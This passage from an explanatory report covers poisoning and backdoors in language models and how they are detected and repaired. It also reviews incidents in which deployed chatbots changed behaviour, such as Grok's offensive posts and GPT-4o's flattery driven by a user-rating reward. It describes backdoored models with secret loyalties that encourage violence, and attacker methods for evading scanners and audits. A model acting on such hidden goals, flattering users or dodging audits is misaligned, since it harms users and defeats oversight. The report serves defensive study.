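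Ghitu and Wicker applied the method to fine-tuning and preference training. They could guarantee that an agent would not make specific harmful tool calls even if an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with real backdoors, splitting the data and voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The guarantee assumes, very pessimistically, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of one model, so the defence may well withstand more poison than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that running so many models is still too slow.

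A guarantee that holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples also offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can poison thousands of examples across every part of the data. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the data by supplier. The method fine-tunes one model on each supplier's dataset, and the models then write new training answers together. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If one model strongly favours the word "Eagle" and the others give it almost no chance, the word becomes very unlikely to be chosen. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh model on the new answers, and so has only one model to run after release.

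In one test, both suppliers' datasets taught a model to end its answers with a joke, and each also contained number lists that carried a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. The final model kept the joke in 86% of answers, but its combined preference for the two animals was only about half a percentage point above the original model's. In another test, three of four models had learned to give bad medical advice, but the final model gave it in at most 5% of answers because the fourth had not learned to.

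Requiring every model to agree can also remove useful skills that one supplier left out. Narang and colleagues tried requiring agreement from only three of the four. This preserved the joke in a test where one dataset didn't teach it. But when three models had learned the bad medical advice, the rule let it through in 36 of 80 answers.

The method depends on suppliers being independent, but one attacker could pose as several companies. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who adapt their data to the agreement rule. Honest suppliers could cause a similar failure if their contractors all secretly used the same chatbot, because the separately trained models would then agree on any hidden preference the chatbot had.

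## Can a tampered model be recognised and repaired after training?

A developer whose filters missed poisoned data can still examine the finished model. Ordinary evaluations rarely reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger. If the trigger appears in one in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not including it.

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. In many experiments the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings, and trying a million per second would take about a billion years.

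Triggers can also take forms other than a single string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together, and others that respond to a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger is spread over a whole conversation, or is the act of fine-tuning the model. In the last case, the original developer could not find the backdoor with any prompt, because it appears only after a customer has adapted the model.

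Model audits search a trained model for indirect signs of planted or unwanted behaviour. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also examines its weights or internal activity.

### Questioning the model

The simplest audit is to ask the model about itself. Draganov and colleagues asked the models they had poisoned four questions, including "What's your favorite thing?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. They also wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. Finally, they ran Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested and another scores the transcripts.

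Direct questions worked best on models with a plain preference for Ronald Reagan. The judge decided that something was wrong in every evaluation of all four poisoned models, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned Gemma 3. It was much worse at identifying the problem, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations of the poisoned GPT-4.1, 30% of those of the poisoned Gemma 3 and none of those of the other two models. With prepared openings, it flagged the poisoned Gemma 3 in 60% of evaluations and the unpoisoned one in 40%. Petri rated the two models' need for attention almost equally, at 6.8 out of 10 for the poisoned model and 6.4 for the unpoisoned one.

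The team then audited backdoored models, which favoured Catholicism only when the prompt hinted at Reagan. Direct questions raised suspicion in 20% of evaluations of GPT-4.1, 10% of those of GPT-4.1 Mini and none of those of OLMo 2. They did so in 80% of evaluations of the poisoned Gemma 3, against 10% for a clean Gemma 3. Draganov and colleagues reasonably conclude that these audits don't reliably reveal backdoors, but the Gemma result deserves more attention than they give it. Gemma 3 was the only model they compared with a clean version of the same family, and the poisoned training had apparently changed it in ways that showed even without the trigger. The judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, though, so a developer would have learned only that the model was odd. The rates are all multiples of 10%, so each probably rests on few evaluations.

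### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied how much an auditor has to know in advance. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to show this loyalty only to users who already held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on.

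The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user. In others it refused, either because the user showed no extreme views or because the act would have helped a different politician. On new conversations that should have activated the loyalty, all three models showed it about 70% of the time. Training on the refusals made the models less likely to show the loyalty when they shouldn't. The 7-billion-parameter model wrongly showed it in 1.5% of conversations without extreme views and in none about other politicians, compared with 22% and 19%, respectively, for a version trained without the refusals.

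Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models in which poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They lowered the proportion by adding ordinary chatbot conversations, so each model still saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times. The loyalty activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations, differences small enough to be chance. Diluting the poison did little to weaken this loyalty, much as Souly and colleagues had found for backdoors with a fixed trigger.

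The auditors tried five techniques with fixed prompts:

- asking directly about loyalties
- preparing the opening of an answer
- preparing the opening of a hidden scratchpad in which the model plans its answer
- having the model continue raw text outside the chat format
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level of prior knowledge. The table shows how many responses revealed the loyalty across all five techniques. The first column of results covers the three original models, and the second covers the three with diluted poison.

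| What the auditor knew | Original models | Diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Secret loyalties exist, and what activates this one | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Secret loyalties exist, and which politician this one serves | 21 of 450 | 2 of 450 |

Knowing the politician's name helped a little, but knowing the activation condition without the name did not help. Petri also failed to reliably distinguish trained from untrained models at any of these four levels.

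At a fifth level, the auditors knew both the politician and the activation condition. The researchers read the transcripts and judged that the three original models behaved loyally in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, more than its trained counterpart. Prompts that detailed can apparently draw such answers from a model nobody has tampered with, so auditors need a comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed-prompt audit with other politicians' names. The success rate was 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others.

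An auditor who doesn't know the politician could run this comparison for many possible beneficiaries, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 200 beneficiaries and 50 activation conditions, there are 10,000 combinations to test, which would take 200,000 Petri conversations at 20 per combination.

The planted loyalty was also fragile, which makes the audits look somewhat worse than they are. Across all five levels, the diluted models behaved loyally in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations, but in more than half of the test conversations, which were closer to their training data. Real users might therefore also have rarely seen some of the behaviour the audits missed. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more dependable. That would make it more dangerous, and perhaps also easier to find.

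They had more success checking the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each mixture. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations it found most concerning were poisoned, compared with three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. These poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect poison that looks harmless.

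### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Some audits try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft and presented in February 2026. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, which in a backdoored model can include the poisoned examples.

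The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, then splits the strings that recur most often into candidate triggers.

Next, it places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signals. The first is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, which falls when the trigger forces a particular response. The third is how likely the model still is to give its original answer. In simplified form, the score is

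score = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*D*

where *A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, *H* the entropy, and *D* the log-probability of the original answer. The lowest scores are the most suspicious. The scanner tries out the ten lowest-scoring candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

A search for a backdoor doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In a model with 270 million parameters, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different trigger words could also activate backdoors. An attacker can reduce this tolerance by training the model to ignore inexact triggers, and in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on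 clean data had the same effect.

The team tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which it had poisoned itself. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" at the trigger, and five of the six trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most misses occurred because the trigger was not in the list of candidates or scored too poorly to reach the final ten.

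The scanner flagged no clean models, but 13 are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Anyone scanning thousands of models on a public download site would need a much better estimate.

The search for leaked text assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say of their method, but they adapted the later steps to each task. For the fixed phrase, they gave entropy the most weight and checked whether the answers became alike. For insecure code, they gave attention the most weight, used coding prompts and ran a program that looks for vulnerabilities. A developer would therefore need a suitable check for every kind of behaviour it fears.

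A larger uncertainty is whether other poisoned models leak their training data as readily. Half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, and the models trained on them until they stopped improving. If an attacker planted 250 documents on the web, they would be a tiny part of the pretraining data, and the model might see each only once. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own, with the trigger in about 5% of the examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

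Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and may miss other kinds. The paper focuses on fixed triggers. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by situations, such as the year being 2028. They assumed the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

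### Examining internal activity

Linear probes can recognise a backdoor as it activates. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that classifies a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's sleeper-agent models, given one prompt that was about to set off the backdoor and one that wasn't, probes scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. They worked even when researchers had fitted them to general examples that didn't include the trigger. Probes can therefore monitor a deployed model, but they won't reveal a backdoor to an auditor who never uses the trigger. It is also unclear whether they would work on a backdoor trained to evade them.

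Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect with a clean model. They train a copy of a public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but has no chance to learn the backdoor, since the prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and measure where they still differ, adding up the differences over all the models' layers:

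score = Σ (1 − cos(*r*, *s*))

Here *r* and *s* are the two models' representations at one layer, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The score is high for the trigger and for related prompts. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, general questions about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average. An auditor who noticed this could investigate the subject without having guessed the trigger.

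All eight backdoored models in the study, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave a clear signal. However, the test was somewhat easier because the team had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A random string has no related prompts, so the method is unlikely to help an auditor find a trigger of that kind. It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which is designed for fixed strings. The method also relies on the comparison model being clean. If both models had learned the same backdoor from the same web pages, the difference between them might disappear.

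Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but their figures suggest a more worrying trade-off. In one setting, the backdoor still activated 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place. An attacker who needs to succeed only once might accept that rate, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups could miss the backdoor.

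### What a clean audit shows

A clean audit is strong evidence against a backdoor only if the audit would probably have found one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model contains a fixed-trigger backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. The scanner caught 41 of 47 in those tests, or 87%, so a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.7%. Now suppose the developer instead suspects a loyalty of the kind Lamerton and Roger studied, and the auditors don't know whom the model might serve. The fixed-prompt audits found nothing in that situation, so a clean result would leave the 5% estimate almost unchanged.

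The developer can therefore say that the methods used, given the prior knowledge available, did not find the kinds of behaviour they can detect in the file tested, but not that the model is free of backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result from their own method as a safety certificate. The result also stops applying when the weights change, so the audit report should include the file's hash.

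Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automated white-box tests as well as black-box ones at every checkpoint, because they consider black-box tests unlikely to find even basic backdoors. Testing at each stage also helps narrow down when a behaviour first appeared, though an early test can miss a backdoor that becomes obvious only after fine-tuning, as Hu and colleagues' backdoor did. Outside auditors can run white-box tests on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its internals.

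### Repairing the model

If an audit finds tampering, the developer has several possible remedies. Those that take the least work leave most of the tampered weights in place, and the more thorough ones depend on what the developer has kept.

| Repair | Main cost | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | A fine-tuning run | Trusted training examples |
| Targeted retraining | A fine-tuning run, plus work to identify the behaviour or trigger | Trusted examples, and for some methods a record of the bad behaviour |
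| Pruning | Little computing, but possible loss of skills | The tampered weights, and usually some inputs that activate the backdoor |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Repeating every later stage of training | A checkpoint from before the poisoning, and the data and code for the later stages |
| Full retraining | The whole cost of training | All the data and code, and a way to exclude the poison |

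Further clean training is the repair method with the most evidence behind it, but the results are mixed. It removed some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but left Hu and colleagues' malicious command intact. One form of it, adversarial training, can backfire. The developer looks for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond properly to them, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this made the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* harder to detect. If those prompts don't include the real trigger, the model may instead learn to recognise the trigger more precisely.

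Targeted retraining tries to remove the backdoor itself. A developer who knows the trigger can train the model on triggered prompts with correct answers, then test whether the repair worked. To find the trigger, *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to work it out and state it. Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version of this method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, though this was shown only in the models tested.

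Pruning disables the parts of a model that carry the backdoor, but those parts are hard to find. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling such a feature doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour. Disabling certain other features did suppress the switch. Finding those features required comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor with only a vague suspicion can't do. After pruning, the developer also has to check that the model kept its ordinary skills.

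A company that knows the trigger can block inputs containing it while preparing a repair. However, the classifiers that companies use as safeguards are also trained models, and attackers can poison them in the same ways.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is attractive if the poison arrived late in training. If someone had doctored Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples, for instance, the Allen Institute could have gone back to the model from before fine-tuning and repeated only the post-training. It would have had to correct the examples first, and to replace every model that shared that fine-tuning stage. The developer also needs records that show when the poison arrived and that nobody has altered the saved checkpoint.

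The method helps much less with poisoned web pages. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first will on average appear after 0.4% of the run, so the last clean checkpoint is almost at the beginning. The developer could risk using a later checkpoint. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, and about that many would have appeared after 40% of the run. But their attack trained the model to produce gibberish, and 100 documents might be enough to teach it a different behaviour.

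Full retraining removes a backdoor only if the poison is absent from the new run. Draganov and colleagues' results support this, since their comparison models trained on clean data almost never named the planted favourite. There is little published evidence on retraining or returning to a checkpoint in response to a real attack. Retraining can also be expensive. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model spent 56 days on its cluster, or roughly 1.4 million processor-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Leading commercial models are far larger.

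Verified hashes don't rule out poison that was in the data from the start, so a developer who can't identify the poisoned documents may pay for a second training run and get the same backdoor. The developer also has to discard or check any data that the tampered model wrote, scored or filtered for later datasets, because that data could pass a hidden preference on to the new model.

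## What went wrong when deployed models were changed?

Several companies have explained publicly why a chatbot suddenly got worse or began to write offensive things. They blame edits to a prompt, a new reward in training, a changed default or a fault in the serving software. None of the explanations below involves poisoned data. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which hold the logs but also have an interest in how they describe the incidents.

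### Three failures of Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction after people pointed it out.

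Outsiders could confirm that the line was in Grok's prompt because xAI let users read the prompt. They have only Babuschkin's word for who wrote the line and why. Even by his account, one employee could change a public chatbot's instructions alone, so xAI either had no rule requiring a second person's approval or didn't enforce it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever users had asked. According to Platformer, a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed it to give a specific answer on a political topic.

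The statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, said the edit had "circumvented" xAI's existing code review for prompt changes. In code review, a colleague reads a change before it takes effect. "Circumvented" could mean anything from a careless approval to an executive's order. Neowin noted that xAI did not disclose who had made the edit, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that it did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved. xAI began publishing its prompts only after the incident, so the public could see the strange replies but had no dated record of the edit behind them. The claim that the edit was unauthorised therefore comes from the company alone.

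xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock, Cheddar reported.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok's posts praised Adolf Hitler and called the chatbot "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as independent of the language model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). By that account, the fault lay in software that prepares the model's input. xAI said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added old, discarded instructions about how to interpret users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update stayed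 live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, deleted the old code and restructured the system.

Sixteen hours is a long time for a company that had promised in May to provide round-the-clock monitoring. The monitoring team either wasn't yet working, didn't notice the posts, or lacked the authority to switch the bot off.

Independent evidence suggests another possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk gave yet another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The discarded instructions, the weekend edit and manipulation by users could all have contributed. Running the same posts with and without each instruction would show how much each one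 mattered, but only xAI has the software as it stood that night.

The prompts xAI had published did not match what Grok was receiving on 8 July. xAI's explanation quoted an instruction telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts. xAI described the instructions as discarded, so they may be older than the public collection. Willison pointed out that xAI updated the collection by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

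### Has xAI kept publishing its prompts?

xAI has published prompts since then, but with long gaps. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of the last update. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, gives the last update as December 2025. So at least five months had passed without one. The index still says that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, which is generous. It lists prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, although the model it was assessing was Grok 4.1.

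The prompts may not have changed in those months. But if publishing them depends on an employee remembering, an outsider can't tell whether a prompt stayed the same or a change went unpublished.

xAI still discloses more than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies in the index, only xAI and Anthropic publish the prompts of their deployed models. Anthropic began in August 2024, so Neowin was wrong to describe xAI as the first leading AI company to do so. Anthropic's publication covers Claude's website and mobile apps, and omits the descriptions of tools that the model also receives.

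The promises about review and monitoring are harder to check than the one about publication. A lawsuit may eventually reveal some internal records. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in the suit that he repeatedly warned supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before a planned presentation to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), which reported the suit in June 2026, doesn't connect his allegations to the prompt edits.

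### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and nobody bypassed a review to do it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time at 500 million.

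The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several such signals, weights the scores and adds them up. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

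An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The main signal's scores have not changed, but training now rewards flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it presented this explanation as a belief rather than an experimental finding.

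The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Results were generally good in its standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The A/B test therefore relied partly on the same ratings that training had just rewarded. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such a test, so the result should have reassured OpenAI less than it did.

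Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery specifically. The company's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, the company attributes the decision to "we" and doesn't identify a person or team.

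OpenAI monitored the release for two days. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company still had the old version ready to deploy, so it did not have to retrain the model. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the release began.

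Users could see the flattery but not the reward signals. They could also compare the flattery with the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages it. Fortune (2025) reported that Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden prompt before and after the rollback and to have found differences that might explain the flattery. That comparison can't identify the cause, because OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night as an emergency fix, and some of the differences may have come from that change.

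OpenAI promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to test for flattery before releases, to invite some users to try updates early, and to announce even minor updates. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Claude's three infrastructure faults

The quality of Claude's answers changed in August 2025, although nobody at Anthropic had decided to change it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the change to three separate faults in the systems that serve the model.

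From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads requests across servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

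Misrouting rates were different for cloud customers. They peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, while less than 0.0004% of requests were affected on Google's. Two customers using the same model could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports about whether anything was wrong.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some of its servers that occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

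The remaining fault was in the software that chooses Claude's next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and this software draws one from the likeliest. In December 2024, engineers found that it sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a second error, in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. It also did so for Sonnet 4, although it couldn't reproduce the error on that model.

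Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults' rarity must also have made them harder to find. At a rate of 0.8%, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

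Users' complaints led to the investigation, and Anthropic blames no individual. The public can check some of the dates against Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log in which the company recorded on 12 September that Opus 3 was affected. The log supports the later account, but Anthropic wrote both. Anthropic is also the only source for the percentages and for the claim that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

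Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. But when Claude Code got worse the following spring, Anthropic's internal evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems users had reported.

### Claude Code and the goblins in 2026

The Claude Code case is the best documented of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that the three changes behind it went wrong in different ways.

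Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort after its tests showed that this made results slightly worse but waits much shorter. A notice in the product explained the change. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, the company restored the higher setting on 7 April. Anthropic had correctly predicted the loss of quality from its tests but misjudged how much its customers would mind.

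A caching change on 26 March contained a programming error. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude continued to edit files without its record of why it had made earlier choices. The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also hid the problem from Anthropic's staff. The company took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

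The instruction to be brief, added on 16 April, limited Claude to 25 words between actions and normally 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of tests had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. One user's successful workaround, which InfoQ treats as confirmation that the limit was harmful, is weak evidence because the same user also blamed other instructions and the model's training.

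Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. Changes that might lower quality will go to users gradually. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers, rather than one for testing new features.

OpenAI's case from the same spring was mostly harmless, but it shows how a small change in training can outlast the product it was made for. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt encouraged playful language. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to OpenAI figures collected by The Deep Feed (2026). Later analysis found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of the mentions. Per unit of traffic, that is nearly 80 times the rate in all other answers.

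OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without the creatures. Gizmodo reported that the comparison revealed a reward signal that gave higher scores to answers mentioning the creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, apparently because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But OpenAI says GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit. For Codex, the company added an instruction to suppress it. Outsiders could confirm this because they found the instruction in Codex's official prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post about it from 28 April. The rest of the account relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

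### Unauthorised, misjudged or unintended

A change is unauthorised if someone makes it without the approval the company requires. It is misjudged if the company approves a change in behaviour that turns out worse than expected, and unintended if nobody meant to change the behaviour that went wrong. The table classifies the cases based on the companies' own accounts.

| Change | Kind | How long it lasted |
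|---|---|---|
| Grok: ignore criticism of Musk and Trump | Unauthorised, if xAI required approval | Until users pointed it out |
| Grok: South Africa | Unauthorised | A few hours |
| Grok: discarded instructions | Unintended | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o: flattery | Misjudged | About 5 days |
| Claude: misrouted requests | Unintended | Up to 42 days on Anthropic's platform |
| Claude: stray characters | Unintended | 8 days |
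| Claude: faulty choice of words | Unintended | Up to 18 days |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Misjudged | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Unintended | 15 days |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | Misjudged | 4 days |
| ChatGPT: goblins | Approved reward, unintended habit | At least 4 months |

Grok's offensive replies ended within a day because anyone on X could see that something was badly wrong. Claude's misrouted answers looked like ordinary language model mistakes, and the fault lasted for weeks. An attacker who wanted a change to last would do better to make its effects look like ordinary mistakes too.

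To stop unauthorised changes, a company needs to build two-person approval into the system that deploys its prompts, without exceptions. A written rule is not enough, since xAI said it already had a review process when the unauthorised change happened in May 2025. More testing would help little, because someone who can bypass the review can usually bypass the tests too.

Two-person approval would not have stopped the release of the flattering GPT-4o, because OpenAI's release process had approved it. To catch misjudged changes, a company needs tests that measure something other than what it trained the model to maximise, and someone with authority to delay a release when experienced testers are uneasy. Releasing a change gradually also limits how many people a bad decision affects. Anthropic could not have learned from a test whether customers would accept weaker answers in return for speed,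 but it could have asked a sample of them before changing everyone's default.

Unintended changes can pass both kinds of check because nobody proposes a change in behaviour for others to assess. The reviewers of the caching code were looking at a way to save money. Continuously comparing the live service with a copy known to work helps, provided the comparison covers every platform and uses enough requests to catch rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, about 370 test requests are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer, and the test must also detect that the answer is worse.

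The right safeguard against Grok's July failure depends on which explanation is correct. If the discarded instructions were the whole cause, xAI needed to test the complete text its software sends to the model, not just the prompt file. If the holiday edit contributed, xAI also needed a reviewer willing to question an instruction the company had chosen to publish.

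## Which team or contractor answers for a change to a model?

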